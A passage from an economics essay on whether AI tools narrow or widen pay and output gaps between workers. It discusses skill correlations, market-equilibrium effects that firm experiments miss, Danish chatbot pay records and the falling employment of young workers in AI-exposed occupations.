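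Much therefore depends on ρ, which the experiments do not estimate. There are reasons to expect it to be negative in many jobs. A correct repair instruction does little good if the customer hung up in anger before hearing it, and a well-written legal memo does harm if nobody noticed that it cites the wrong statute. But these examples were chosen to illustrate a negative ρ, and in other jobs a strength in one task may offset a weakness in another.

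The right measure also depends on the question. If a firm pays a fixed sum per problem solved, the ratio of two workers' outputs equals the ratio of their pay, and the difference in their outputs determines the dollar gap in their pay. A firm that wants to know what it loses by assigning a problem to the weaker worker needs the difference.

Experiments that report results in standard deviations measure gaps between workers as differences in a fixed unit. Grades also have a ceiling. On a scale that stops at 7, a strong writer who already scores close to 7 has almost no room to improve, so the grades can show weak writers catching up but not strong writers pulling away. An experiment graded this way could miss the widening that the model predicts.

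### How skills go together in real workforces

The sign of the effect depends on the skill correlation, so Benzell and Myers look for evidence of how skills are correlated. Earlier research mostly covers broad categories of skill. Cognitive and social skills tend to go together, with correlations from about 0.1 to 0.7. Cognitive and manual skills are roughly unrelated or mildly negatively correlated (−0.4 to 0.1), and the correlation between social and manual skills is clearly negative (−0.4 to −0.6). Cognitive skills are strongly correlated with each other, at about 0.7 for mathematics and literacy.

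They also make their own estimate from the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which has followed a sample of Americans since 1997. The survey has scores on both parts of the SAT, the American college admission test, for 1,618 employed people. The correlation between their mathematical and verbal scores is 0.61. It is close to 0.8 in some parts of the economy, including professional and administrative services, food preparation and cleaning, and about 0.3 to 0.5 in legal services and the information sector. They find no industry or occupation in which it is negative.

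This fits the experiments, most of which test cognitive work, where skills are positively correlated, with tools that were better than the weakest participants and worse than the strongest. The model predicts a narrowing in those conditions. Benzell and Myers rightly call this explanation speculative, since none of these experiments measured each participant's skill in each task separately. SAT scores, which people earn as teenagers, are also an indirect measure of how well they find fixes or calm customers at work. The scores leave out people who never took the test, who are common in several of the occupations concerned.

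Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, use a finer method. They sort about 19,000 work activities from a US government database into 38 kinds of task, and estimate people's skill at each from their earnings and choice of jobs. Suppose economists code and write, while software engineers only code. If someone has held both jobs, their pay as an engineer shows how well they code, and their pay as an economist then shows how well they write.

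Their estimates cover the correlation between every pair of the 38 skills, and show that people differ much more in some tasks than in others. The differences are large in analysing systems and writing technical documents, and small in physical labour and preparing meals. Language models can generally do more of the tasks in which people differ most. For the model of Benzell and Myers, this suggests that the gap can narrow a lot when AI takes over such a task, and that the later widening depends on how much workers differ in the remaining tasks.

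Freund and Mann acknowledge that they cannot easily check any single correlation against outside evidence, though their method did recover known correlations from artificial data. A greater weakness is that people in their model change occupation far too often. Only 18 per cent stay in the same one from year to year, compared with 63 per cent in the data, probably because the model leaves out the costs of moving. Since Freund and Mann infer skills partly from the jobs people choose, someone who stays in a job because retraining is expensive may look better suited to it than they are.

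Skills can also change after a machine arrives. Lise and Postel-Vinay (2020), in *Multidimensional Skills, Sorting, and Human Capital Accumulation*, model workers whose skills grow when they use them and fade when they don't. Under this model, an agent who stops finding fixes would slowly get worse at it, and the skill correlation in the team would drift from what it was during the experiment. However, agents in the customer-support study kept some of their gains during outages of the assistant, which points the other way.

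### Why colleagues may differ from the population

A positive correlation across the whole workforce does not guarantee one inside a firm. Benzell and Myers show this with a version of Michael Kremer's O-ring theory, named after the part whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In this theory a firm's output is the product of its workers' outputs, so one worker's poor output reduces the value of everyone else's. Good workers are therefore worth most alongside other good workers, and firms that already employ the best can afford to pay the most for them. In the extreme case, everybody in a firm has the same output.

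Suppose one firm employs two people with skills of 4 and 2 and of 2 and 4, and another employs two with skills of 16 and 8 and of 8 and 16. Across all four people the skill correlation is positive, about 0.4. Within each firm it is perfectly negative, because two colleagues with the same total output can differ only if each is better at a different task. For a large population in which the logarithms of both skills follow a normal distribution, Benzell and Myers derive

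corr_firm = −exp(−σ²(1 − corr_pop)/2)

where corr_pop is the skill correlation in the whole population and σ² is the variance of each log skill. This is negative for any value of corr_pop. With σ² = 1 and the SAT figure of 0.61, the correlation inside firms would be −0.82.

The result is too strong to take literally. If firms sorted people this perfectly, colleagues in the same job would all produce the same amount, and there would be no output gap for a tool to narrow. In the first firm above, both workers produce 2.83. A tool that finds fixes with a capability of 4 raises the second worker's output to 4 and leaves the first worker's unchanged, so it creates a gap. But the customer-support agents' output already differed a great deal before the assistant arrived. Benzell and Myers accept that imperfect sorting weakens the effect, and that if firms hired at random, the correlation inside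 them would equal the one outside.

Even a weak version of the argument affects how to read the evidence, though. Cruces and colleagues recruited participants from the general public, while other teams studied the staff of one company. The same tool could narrow the gap among the general public and widen it among a company's staff, and both studies could be correct. An average of the two results would not describe either group.

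### What happens to the skills that remain

In practice, the gap will widen again only if skill in the tasks that machines don't do becomes more valuable. Older evidence suggests that this happens. Bessen, Denk and Meng (2022), in *The Remainder Effect*, argue that automating some tasks raises the return to doing the others well. For example, when cash machines took over much of the counting of money, selling and talking to customers became more important for bank tellers. They also cite a study of highly automated textile mills around the world, where output per worker varied sixfold even between similar mills with identical equipment. The workers differed in how reliably and quickly they did what the machines could not.

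The reasoning is the same as in the two-task job. Improving a support agent's handling of customers from 2 to 8 raises output by 1.41 if the agent's own fixes have a quality of 1, and by 5.66 if a machine supplies fixes with a quality of 16.

To test the idea, Bessen and colleagues studied 5,759 cases in which a firm sharply increased its hiring of software developers, which they took as a sign that it was automating some of its work. Most of these cases involved ordinary business software. Afterwards, the firms listed more specific skills in their job advertisements and offered new staff 8.7 per cent more pay, controlling for the characteristics of the job. This happened in routine and non-routine jobs, and in jobs with and without a degree requirement.

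The study has no data on individual workers' output, so it cannot show that a gap between two colleagues closed and reopened. Firms also chose when to automate, and those that did may have been about to raise pay anyway. The study does support the part of the model that matters most after the turning point, which is that employers value the remaining skills more when machines do the rest of the work.

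Benzell and Myers leave out another skill that remains, skill in using the tool. In their model, workers always know whether the machine is better than they are, so a tool can never lower anyone's output. In practice it can, as it did when GPT-4 misled consultants and when Kenyan entrepreneurs did worse with an AI adviser. Benzell and Myers consider this an important extension of their model. If people who are good at their jobs are also good at judging the machine's advice, the gap could widen well before the machine overtakes them. If veterans resist the tool more than others do, the gap could narrow for longer.

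### Whether the direction of the effect survives

Benzell and Myers reply to the objection that these experiments leave out later adjustments by suggesting that the adjustments would change the size of the effect but might not change its sign. In that case, a technology that favours weaker workers in the experiment would still favour them in the end. That would be worth knowing, since much of the interest in these studies is in which workers the technology favours.

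Their own model makes this hard to rely on, because the sign of the partial equilibrium effect can change even before pay and employment adjust. Those adjustments take years, and the technology improves in the meantime. The assistant in the customer-support study ran on GPT-3, and by 2026 firms could buy far better models. In the first example, an experiment with the same two workers in the same job would show a narrower gap at a capability of 4 and a wider gap at 16. If capability rises from 4 to 16 in the time wages take to respond, the early experiment gives the wrong sign even for the partial equilibrium effect at that point.

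Whether a tool narrows or widens the gap also depends on who does the job, which also adjusts. Suppose a tool deals with customers and has a capability of 4. If one worker has a skill of 4 in finding fixes and 8 in dealing with customers, and another has skills of 1 and 2, the tool narrows the gap between them from 4.24 to 3.66. If the first worker's skills are instead 4 and 1, it widens the gap from 0.59 to 2. A firm that lost its best all-rounder and hired a specialist in finding fixes would move from the first case to the second. In Benzell and Myers's model of how workers sort into jobs, sorting turns a positive correlation between skills into a negative one.

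It is also unclear which sign is supposed to persist, because the gap can widen when measured as a difference and narrow when measured as a ratio. In the Cobb-Douglas example at a capability of 16, the difference between the workers is larger than before automation, while the ratio is half of what it was.

A narrowing gap can still widen again in models that let workers adjust. In *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026), workers distribute themselves across tasks. Productivity suffers most from tasks that too few people do, while wage inequality comes from workers crowding into a narrow set of tasks. As AI tools improve, productivity and inequality can therefore move in the same direction at one stage and in opposite directions at another.

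Benzell and Myers describe their model as "silent on longer-run inequality effects in general equilibrium", so their results do not show that the effect on inequality will keep the same direction. Expecting it to is most reasonable when the tool has stopped improving and the job's staff and tasks hardly change. Few employers would leave a job in that state for long. Once a machine finds the fixes to customers' problems, a firm has good reason to look for people who are excellent with customers but were never good at finding fixes.

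## What a comparison of treated and untreated workers leaves out

Even if a tool has stopped improving and a job's staff and tasks stay the same, pay can change in ways that an experiment misses, because the price of the work depends on how many of the workers competing to do it have the tool.

### One worker's access and everybody's

Describing each worker by two possible outcomes, Y(1) and Y(0), is enough only if it makes no difference to a worker who else has the tool. If it does make a difference, the outcome needs a second entry:

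Y(a, s)

Here a is 1 if the worker has access and 0 if not, and s is the share of the market with access. The market includes everyone who competes for the same customers or jobs, so one firm is usually a tiny part of it.

An experiment inside one firm estimates

Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)

with s so close to 0 that the difference hardly matters. The effect of full adoption is Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0), and it has two parts:

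Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) = [Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)] + [Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)]

The first bracket is the experimental result. The second is what happens to a worker who already has the tool when everybody else gets it too. If the same thing happens to workers without the tool, so that Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0) is just as large, the second bracket is a *common market effect*. No comparison of users with non-users can show it, at any level of adoption, because it is in both figures and disappears when researchers subtract one from the other. (A fall in price cuts everybody's pay by the same percentage, not by the same number of dollars, so the cancellation is exact when Y is the logarithm of pay.)

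Whether s matters depends on the outcome. A support agent doesn't answer customers more slowly when agents in another city have the same assistant, so the second bracket may be close to zero for output per hour, but it can be large for pay.

### The assumption of no interference

Y(1) and Y(0) are enough under a condition that statisticians call the stable unit treatment value assumption. Imbens and Rubin, in *Causality*, state it in two parts: nobody's outcome varies with the treatment of others, and each treatment comes in only one version. They illustrate the first part with two people who have headaches and may each take an aspirin. If they are far apart, each has two possible outcomes. If they share a room, and one person's complaints keep the other's headache going, each has four, depending on who takes a pill. Imbens and Rubin call the absence of such effects an assumption, "often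 a strong and controversial one".

Morris's *The stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA)* traces the assumption to a 1958 book by the statistician David Cox, and its name to Donald Rubin in 1980. Agricultural researchers had long left guard rows between plots so that treating one plot would not affect the next. Morris points out that economists also worry about a problem guard rows do not solve. Guard rows make a comparison of fertilised and unfertilised plots sound, but the result from a few plots may not hold once every farm uses the fertiliser, because harvests then grow everywhere and the price of grain falls.

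A trial in one firm is usually like the well-separated plots. With s near 0, the treated workers barely move the market, so the control group is a fair comparison and the study has internal validity, but it estimates the effect only at s = 0.

Munro, Wager and Xu (2021), in *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium*, work out what such a trial can and cannot estimate. With 100 workers there are 2 to the power of 100 possible patterns of access, too many to analyse, so they assume that people affect one another only through market prices. They define the average direct effect as the effect of a person's treatment on that person's own outcome, and the average indirect effect as the total effect of one person's treatment on everybody else's outcomes. Together, the two show how the average outcome changes if slightly more people are treated, and they approximate the effect of treating everybody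 instead of nobody.

Munro and colleagues prove that an ordinary randomised trial in a large market recovers the direct effect at the prices that hold during the trial, but not the indirect effect. To estimate the indirect effect, researchers must know how far the treatment shifts supply and demand, how far prices must then move to bring the two back into balance, and how much outcomes respond to those prices. They can measure the first from the trial, but the other two require separate evidence on how buyers and sellers react to prices. The margin of error around the direct effect also depends on these reactions, because prices vary a little with the particular people in the market.

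### A market of 100 workers

Suppose 100 people do the same job and compete with one another. The weaker fifty each make 1 unit a day, and the other fifty each make 2. A unit sells for 1. Because employers compete, workers earn the value of what they make, so the weaker group earns 1 a day and the stronger group earns 2. Workers in the weaker group could also earn 1 a day in another job.

A tool now raises the weaker group's output to 1.3 and does nothing for the stronger group. An experiment on a few of these workers would measure a 30 per cent gain for the weaker group and none for the stronger, and no participant would lose anything.

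When all 100 have the tool, total output rises from 150 units to 165, or 10 per cent. Customers will buy the extra units only at a lower price. If the elasticity of demand is ε, they buy 150 × P^(−ε) units at price P. With ε = 0.5 the price has to fall to

P = 1.1^(−1/0.5) = 0.83

and the weaker group then earns 1.3 × 0.83 = 1.07, a rise of 7 per cent, while the stronger group earns 1.65, a fall of 17 per cent.

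That assumes nobody joins the occupation. But the job now pays the weaker group 1.07, while people with the same skills earn 1 elsewhere. If those people can enter freely and use the tool equally well, they will keep entering until the price P falls to 0.77, where the job pays them 1.3 × P = 1. At that price customers buy 171 units. The original workers make 165 of them, so about five entrants, making 1.3 units each, supply the other 6. With a demand elasticity of 2, customers would buy 253.5 units and about 68 people would enter.

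| | Price | Weaker group's pay | Stronger group's pay | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| A few workers have the tool | 1.00 | 1.30 | 2.00 | 0.65 |
| All have it, no entry, elasticity 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.07 | 1.65 | 0.65 |
| All have it, no entry, elasticity 2 | 0.95 | 1.24 | 1.91 | 0.65 |
| All have it, free entry, any elasticity | 0.77 | 1.00 | 1.54 | 0.65 |

The experiment gives the correct ratio of pay between the two groups in every row, but not the correct changes in pay behind it. Read as a forecast, it implies that weaker workers gain 30 per cent and stronger workers lose nothing. With free entry, weaker workers gain nothing, stronger workers lose 23 per cent, and customers benefit through lower prices.

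With free entry, the elasticity of demand affects how many people do the job but not their pay, since pay depends on what entrants could earn elsewhere. If demand is very inelastic, people leave instead of entering. At an elasticity of 0.2, for instance, about five of the weaker workers would leave, and pay would again settle at 1.00 and 1.54.

These results depend on strong assumptions. One is that pay elsewhere stays at 1, which is plausible when 68 people move but not when millions do. If the job is a large part of the economy and draws in so many people that other employers have to raise wages, the weaker group keeps some of its gain. Another assumption is that customers see no difference between weak and strong workers' output, so both sell at the same price. Changing it also changes the ratio.

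### Why a smaller or larger trial does not help

In the last example, either a handful of workers or all of them had the tool. If instead 25 of the 50 weaker workers get it, with an elasticity of 0.5 and no entry, output rises by 5 per cent and the price falls to 0.91. The weaker workers with the tool earn 1.18, and those without it earn 0.91. Researchers who compare these two groups find a difference of 30 per cent, as in the small trial. But the weaker workers with the tool are only 18 per cent better off than before, and those without it are 9 per cent worse off. When everybody gets the tool, the weaker group gains 7 per cent.

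Minton and Mulligan (2024), in *A Market Interpretation of Treatment Effects*, distinguish these three figures in general terms: the gap between treated and untreated (here 30 per cent), the effect on the treated (18), and the effect of treating the whole market, which they call the scale effect (7). They show that the effect on the treated is a weighted average of the other two, and that the scale effect's weight usually grows with the share treated. In the example, half of the eventual users have the tool, and 18 is about halfway between 30 and 7. As the share treated approaches zero, the effect on the treated approaches 30 and contains no information about the scale effect.

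A small trial avoids disturbing the control group but provides no information about the market. A larger trial disturbs the control group more, yet the measured gap between treated and untreated workers stays the same. Minton and Mulligan show that, in a market without frictions, the scale effect cannot be calculated from this gap and the effect on treated workers alone, because the weight needed for the calculation is unknown.

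Their own illustration, the closest published match to the example above, is an industry in which some suppliers become more productive. If demand is inelastic, the treated suppliers' revenue rises relative to that of their competitors, but the industry's total revenue falls when all are treated. The comparison then gives the wrong sign for the effect on total revenue. The same thing happens in the example above with an elasticity of 0.5, where the combined pay of all 100 workers falls from 150 to 136, although the tool made half of them more productive and none of them less.

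In the example, giving the tool to one worker raises that worker's pay by 0.29 and lowers the pay of each of the other 99 by well under one per cent. Their losses add up to 0.59, about twice the gain. No experiment could detect a loss that small in any one person's pay, but the loss grows in proportion as others adopt the tool.

### How large the missing part can be

The tuition subsidy that Heckman, Lochner and Taber simulated is the best-known case in which economists have put numbers on both parts. Wager and Xu (2019), in *Experimenting in Equilibrium*, express it in two formulas. Write V(w, c) for the average value of going to college when the wage premium for graduates is w and the cost is c. A grant of g lowers the cost to c − g, and if many people get it, it also lowers the premium from w₀ to w₁. A small randomised trial measures

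V(w₀, c − g) − V(w₀, c)

while the effect of offering the grant to everybody is

V(w₁, c − g) − V(w₀, c)

The trial leaves the college wage premium at its initial level because a few hundred extra graduates cannot change it. When Heckman and colleagues simulated a $500 tuition subsidy, the increase in college enrollment was more than ten times as large with wages held fixed as when wages could adjust.

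Their simulation of a $5,000 subsidy also shows why no group can serve as a control, because the policy changes the pay even of people whose college decision it doesn't affect. About 53 per cent of people would stay out of college with or without the subsidy, and their lifetime earnings rise by about $9,500 in 1995 dollars, before the extra tax that pays for it. About 44 per cent would go to college either way, and their earnings fall by about $7,700 on the same basis.

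The subsidy draws 2.5 per cent of the population into college, but another 0.3 per cent who would have gone without it decide not to, because a degree is now worth less. A trial could hardly detect this second group, because a grant gives nobody a reason to turn down college when the college premium is fixed.

For a single person deciding whether to go to college, however, the estimate with fixed wages is still correct. In the simulation, a degree raises that person's earnings after ten years of work by about 30 per cent whether or not wages adjust, because one person's choice does not affect the market. The error comes from applying the estimate to the whole country.

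Heckman and colleagues criticise researchers on treatment effects for thinking of every programme as a drug, which can help a patient without affecting society at large. They note that labour economists had already addressed this problem in H. Gregg Lewis's 1963 book on trade unions, which distinguished the effect of union membership on one worker from its effect when a whole industry is unionised.

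The market-wide effects that this comparison leaves out can make the total effect smaller or larger than the experiment's estimate. Wager and Xu describe a ride-sharing platform that raises its rate for a few randomly chosen drivers, who then drive more. If it raises the rate for all drivers, more of them share the same passengers and each spends more time waiting, so driving increases by less than expected from the experiment. But subsidies for renewable power might have a larger effect across the whole market than in a trial, if they allow new renewable producers to replace conventional ones. The same could happen with a tool that helps firms so much that they expand and hire.

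### Four reasons, and which of them more data would cure

As the example shows, the comparison is incomplete because treated and untreated workers share a market. Recruiting more workers from that market only gives a more precise estimate of the same quantity. Comparisons between groups in very large datasets have the same problem. Acemoglu and colleagues used data on 500 groups of American workers from 1980 to 2016, and found that a group that lost 10 per cent of its tasks to automation saw its wages fall by 12 per cent relative to other groups. They stress that these comparisons cannot give the full effect on real wages. Any productivity gain that raises every group's pay ends up in the regression's constant, which is the same for all groups. The comparisons also leave out "ripple effects", in which displaced workers compete for other groups' tasks and push down those groups' pay. Macroeconomists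 who study stimulus payments call the same difficulty the missing intercept.

An experiment can include the price change by comparing separate markets, such as a region where workers have the tool and one where they do not, provided few workers or customers move between them. But randomising by market makes the sample much smaller. Wager and Xu give the example of a platform with 200 million customers in 100 countries, which has an effective sample of at most 100 if it randomises by country. Researchers who run experiments on whole firms or labour markets accept a smaller sample to capture these wider effects. Separate markets are harder to find for AI than for most tools, because a firm can buy office work from another region or continent.

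*People who change jobs* are missing for a more practical reason. When someone leaves the firm, the researcher can no longer record their output, and when someone joins later, the researcher has no earlier output by which to classify them as weak or strong. Researchers could fill part of this gap with other data, such as payroll or tax records that follow leavers to their next jobs. But they would still see only the moves that people make at current wages. In the example, workers enter because anybody with the right skills can pick up the tool and earn more than 1. During a trial, the firm doesn't admit outsiders on those terms and the rest of the market has not changed, so hardly anyone has a reason to move.

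Redesigning a job means rewriting training, software and pay grades, and an employer will not go to that expense when only a few scattered workers have the tool. If 5 agents out of 100 have an assistant that can reset passwords, the other 95 still have to know how to do it, and the firm is likely to keep sending each customer to whichever agent is free. Adding more firms to the experiment would not help if each still had only a few treated agents. To observe a redesign, researchers would need to treat whole teams or firms, then wait for managers to reorganize the work.

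The last reason that comparing treated and untreated workers leaves out some effects is time, and this is the only one that a longer follow-up would fix. The long-run result in the tuition simulation compares two settled states of the economy, which are reached only after whole generations have made their choices about college. Most of the AI experiments last hours or months. Longer ones are hard to run because people in the control group get hold of the tool or refuse to go on without it, as METR found with its software developers, and because the tool itself changes. A ten-year trial on 100 agents scattered across a country would record how their skills and careers developed, but it would be too small to affect wages.

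### From "weaker workers gain most" to "wage inequality will fall"

The forecast that many readers draw from the experiments needs at least five premises:

1. The tool raises the output of weaker workers by more than that of stronger workers in the same job.
2. Workers' pay follows their output.
3. The pay gap narrows as much when everybody has the tool as when a few have it.
4. The people who do the job, and the tasks it consists of, stay much the same.
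5. Narrower pay gaps inside jobs mean a narrower spread across the whole workforce.

The experiments directly test only the claim about output. That result may reverse when the machine overtakes the best workers, as it does in Benzell and Myers's model, and the gap between workers' output can narrow as a ratio while it widens as a difference. Researchers can address both objections by repeating the experiment with each new tool and reporting both measures, which would cost little and settle the matter for that tool.

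Pay follows output only loosely in the short run, and an employer that pays a fixed wage could keep the extra output of its weaker staff. Relative pay could plausibly catch up with relative output over a few years, because employers who underpay people would lose them to competitors. But this relies on workers moving between employers, which a fixed-workforce experiment excludes, and it happens slowly where workers find it hard to show a new employer how good they have become.

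The third premise is easier to defend if the question is about a gap between two workers, because the market effect common to both should then cancel out. Minton and Mulligan credit Sraer and Thesmar, who study differences between firms, with a case of this kind, in which, under their assumptions, the indirect effects drop out and a small trial gives the right answer for the whole market. In the example, too, the ratio was 0.65 at every stage.

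That works because the weaker and the stronger group sell the same thing at the same price. If customers instead see their work as two different products, the weaker group's extra output lowers the price of its own work relative to the stronger group's. The size of this effect depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, the percentage by which purchases of one product rise relative to the other when its relative price falls by one per cent. With the numbers of workers fixed and an elasticity of 2, the pay ratio rises from 0.50 to only 0.57. At 1 it does not change, and below 1 the weaker group falls further behind, although it is the only one whose output rose. The assumption that both groups sell the same thing is therefore safest in jobs where the customer doesn't care who did the work, such as a support chat that goes to any free agent. It is weakest in jobs like law, where clients do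 not regard an associate's memo as a substitute for a partner's advice.

Lichtinger disputes the assumption that the people in a job stay the same, since equal gains among those still employed do little for workers whose positions have been cut. If firms respond to the tool by hiring fewer beginners, the spread of pay among their staff may narrow only because the lowest-paid people have gone. The best reply, which Lichtinger also gives, is that lower barriers to entry would reduce pay in the occupations they used to protect. That would reduce inequality between occupations, which the experiments also miss. Evidence on who changes jobs and whom employers hire can show which effect is stronger, but the output gap in an experiment cannot. The output gap also can't show the effect of changes in a job's tasks. A job that loses its routine work may reward skills on which the weaker workers never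 caught up.

How automating one occupation affects inequality across the whole workforce depends on where that occupation ranks in pay. In the example with free entry and an elasticity of 0.5, average pay in the occupation falls from 1.50 to 1.26, which widens the gap with better-paid occupations and narrows the gap with lower-paid ones.

The effect on inequality also depends on how much AI helps each occupation. Lichtinger and Hosseini predict larger productivity gains in occupations that require more expertise, which would widen pay gaps, while the fall in entry barriers would narrow them. The net effect depends on which is larger, and Lichtinger expects it to vary across the economy.

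The Argentine experiment narrowed the gap between education groups, which gives some support to the optimistic view because people with different levels of education tend to hold different jobs. But a less educated person who can now solve a business problem nearly as well as a graduate benefits only if an employer offers them the job.

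## Workers changing jobs and employers changing whom they hire

Whether employers make such offers depends on changes that a study of people already in the job cannot measure. People enter or leave an occupation or change employers within it, and employers decide not to create or refill posts. Any of these changes can raise or lower wage inequality, depending on who is affected and what they would have earned otherwise.

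When workers enter an occupation from worse-paid jobs, pay across the workforce becomes more equal, because the newcomers earn more than before and their competition holds down the pay of better-paid workers, as in the invented market of 100 workers. Pay becomes less equal if the people who use AI to change occupation were already well paid, such as accountants who move into software. Newcomers usually start at the bottom of the pay scale, so pay within an occupation that attracts many of them can become more unequal even if nobody's pay has fallen.

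When workers leave an occupation, the effect on overall pay inequality depends on what their next jobs pay. If the lowest-paid support agents leave for warehouse jobs that pay less, pay becomes more equal among the remaining agents but less equal across the workforce. If they leave for better-paid jobs, pay becomes more equal in both groups.

Changing employers can help beginners' pay catch up with their output. But it can also widen pay gaps if the firms that make the best use of AI also pay the most and hire the strongest workers away from other firms.

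Reduced hiring is the hardest change to notice because nobody loses a job. Suppose a firm employs ten beginners at $16 an hour and ten veterans at $24, so the standard deviation of pay is $4. As beginners leave, the firm replaces only some of them, until four remain. The standard deviation falls to $3.61, and pay inside the firm looks more equal. But the six people the firm would otherwise have employed now work in cafés for $13 an hour, and the standard deviation across all twenty people has risen to $5.01.

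To see these moves, researchers need records that follow people between employers, and some way of telling who uses AI.

### Danish workers in the pay records

For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) worked with Denmark's statistics office to survey workers in 11 occupations where chatbots are likely to matter early: accountants, customer support specialists, financial advisers, human resources staff, IT support specialists, journalists, lawyers, marketing professionals, office clerks, software developers and teachers. The latest survey, in late 2024, drew about 25,000 complete responses from 7,000 workplaces. The office then matched each person's responses to monthly records of their earnings, hours, occupation and employer up to December 2024, two years after the launch of ChatGPT.

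By then chatbots were common in these jobs. About 43 per cent of employers encouraged their use, another 21 per cent allowed it and 6 per cent banned it. The share of workers who had used a chatbot at work was 41 per cent where the employer did nothing, and 93 per cent where the employer encouraged use, bought a company chatbot and provided training.

Humlum and Vestergaard compared users with non-users before and after ChatGPT, with an equation similar to the one for the customer-support study:

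Y_it = α_i + Σ β_τ·A_i·1{t = τ} + Σ λ_τ·X_i·1{t = τ} + ε_it

Y_it is the earnings of worker i in month t, and A_i equals 1 if the worker uses chatbots. 1{t = τ} equals 1 in month τ and 0 otherwise. α_i and ε_it mean the same as before, and X_i stands for age, gender, experience and occupation, whose influence may change from month to month. The sums run over all months, except that the first omits November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. β_τ therefore measures how much the earnings gap between users and non-users in month τ differs from the gap in November 2022.

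Chatbot users did earn more. The difference was about 9 per cent for users whose employers encouraged them and 4 per cent for the rest, but it was there before ChatGPT existed and did not grow afterwards. Humlum and Vestergaard can rule out an average effect on earnings of more than 2 per cent, and they found nothing in hours or hourly wages either. (Users' earnings were already on a slightly better trend before 2022, which the 2 per cent figure allows for.)

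They also looked at the most intensive users, because an average could hide gains for a few. Pay had not moved for workers who reported saving more than an hour a day (an hour is about 13 per cent of a seven-and-a-half-hour day), for daily users, or for people whose employers provided the full package. They found no significant effect in any single occupation, though those estimates are much less precise. Most workers in these occupations negotiate with their employers every year, so they had had chances to ask for higher pay.

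This is evidence against the premise that pay follows output, at least over two years. When asked directly, 97.7 per cent of users and 99.5 per cent of non-users said chatbots had not affected their earnings. Workers may overestimate how much time they save. They may also accept the same pay because the chatbot makes the job more pleasant, or employers may see no reason to reward the use of a tool they did not ask for. Whatever the reason, narrowing differences in output between workers would have done little to narrow differences in pay in these workplaces.

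Chatbots changed what people worked on, and 85 per cent of users put the time they saved into other tasks. About 8 per cent of users in workplaces without a chatbot policy had taken on entirely new tasks, compared with roughly 17 per cent in workplaces with one. Of the new tasks connected to AI, about 42 per cent involved producing content, 35 per cent involved checking AI's work or dealing with ethics and compliance, and 26 per cent involved fitting the tools into the workplace, for instance by writing rules for their use. Some of the extra work fell on people who did not use chatbots. Among teachers who did not use them, one in ten reported new work, mostly monitoring and responding to pupils' use of AI.

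### Who changed occupation

Users did differ from non-users in one outcome in the pay records. Humlum and Vestergaard took each worker's occupation in December 2024 and counted the hours the worker had spent in it in every earlier month. These hours are much the same throughout for someone who never moved, and zero before 2023 for someone who arrived that year. Between November 2022 and December 2024, users' hours in their latest occupation rose by about 4 per cent of a full-time job more than non-users' hours. If everyone worked full time, this gap would be consistent with 14 of every 100 users changing occupation in those two years, compared with 10 of every 100 non-users.

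The association was strongest among IT support staff and, less clearly, office clerks, who need no formal licence and can often choose their own tools. It was absent among teachers and accountants, who need years of prior education. It was also much stronger for people who used chatbots every day than for occasional users, while the employer's policy made little difference. These patterns fit the idea, suggested by the experiments, that a chatbot supplies some of the expertise a newcomer lacks.

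Still, people chose whether to use the chatbots, and Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that the causation could run the other way, since people who have just changed jobs may turn to a chatbot because they have a lot to learn. They find it reassuring that users were no more mobile than others before ChatGPT. This rules out the possibility that users had always changed jobs more often, but not the possibility that changing jobs led them to use chatbots. Someone who changed occupation in 2021 was no longer a newcomer in late 2024 and had no special need of help, so under either explanation we would see no difference in mobility before 2022 and higher mobility among users afterwards.

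Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for chatbot users who switched occupations than for other Danish workers employed at both dates. This gap may not be due to chatbots, because the comparison group includes everyone who stayed in their occupation, and people often switch because the new occupation pays better. However, moving to occupations that generally pay more explains only about 3 of the 12 points. A fairer test would compare these users with non-users who switched.

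The workers who changed occupations were already in relatively well-paid ones. Their old occupations paid a premium 0.46 standard deviations above the average for the economy, and their new ones 0.53. Such moves could slightly widen the spread of pay across the workforce. The sample limits this conclusion because Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed only people employed in the 11 occupations in June 2024. Their survey of users shows who had moved into those jobs, but not who had moved out or failed to get in.

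### Young workers in exposed jobs

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, an update of a paper first released in August 2025, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied the people who failed to get hired. They used records from ADP, a payroll company, on 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of American firms. They ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how much a language model could in principle speed up their tasks, and divided them into fifths.

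Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three fifths. The exposed group was therefore 19 per cent smaller than it would have been if it had grown at the same rate as the others. In July 2025 this shortfall was 15 per cent. Experienced workers in exposed occupations show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent.

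Almost none of this would appear in an experiment with a fixed workforce. The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. Young workers also became less likely to leave their jobs, and this drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in others. Base pay did not diverge in the same way, so the adjustment so far has been in who has a job rather than in pay.

Employment of young workers fell most in occupations where people mainly hand tasks over to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found this using records of how people use Anthropic's Claude. They compared occupations simultaneously on how much people use Claude for the occupation's tasks, how much they use it to automate those tasks, and how much they use it to support their own work. Among workers aged 22 to 25, only automation was associated with lower employment, by about 10 percentage points for each standard deviation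 increase. The association weakened steadily with age. Supportive use was associated with slightly faster employment growth among workers over 40.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues rightly call their findings descriptive, because the occupations most exposed to AI employ more graduates, and young graduates may have fared worse after 2022 for other reasons. Without controls, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves the gap to 9 points, which is only marginally distinguishable from zero. But this control may also remove part of AI's effect, because language models may be best at the skills universities teach. The data cannot separate that effect from other causes of weak graduate employment.

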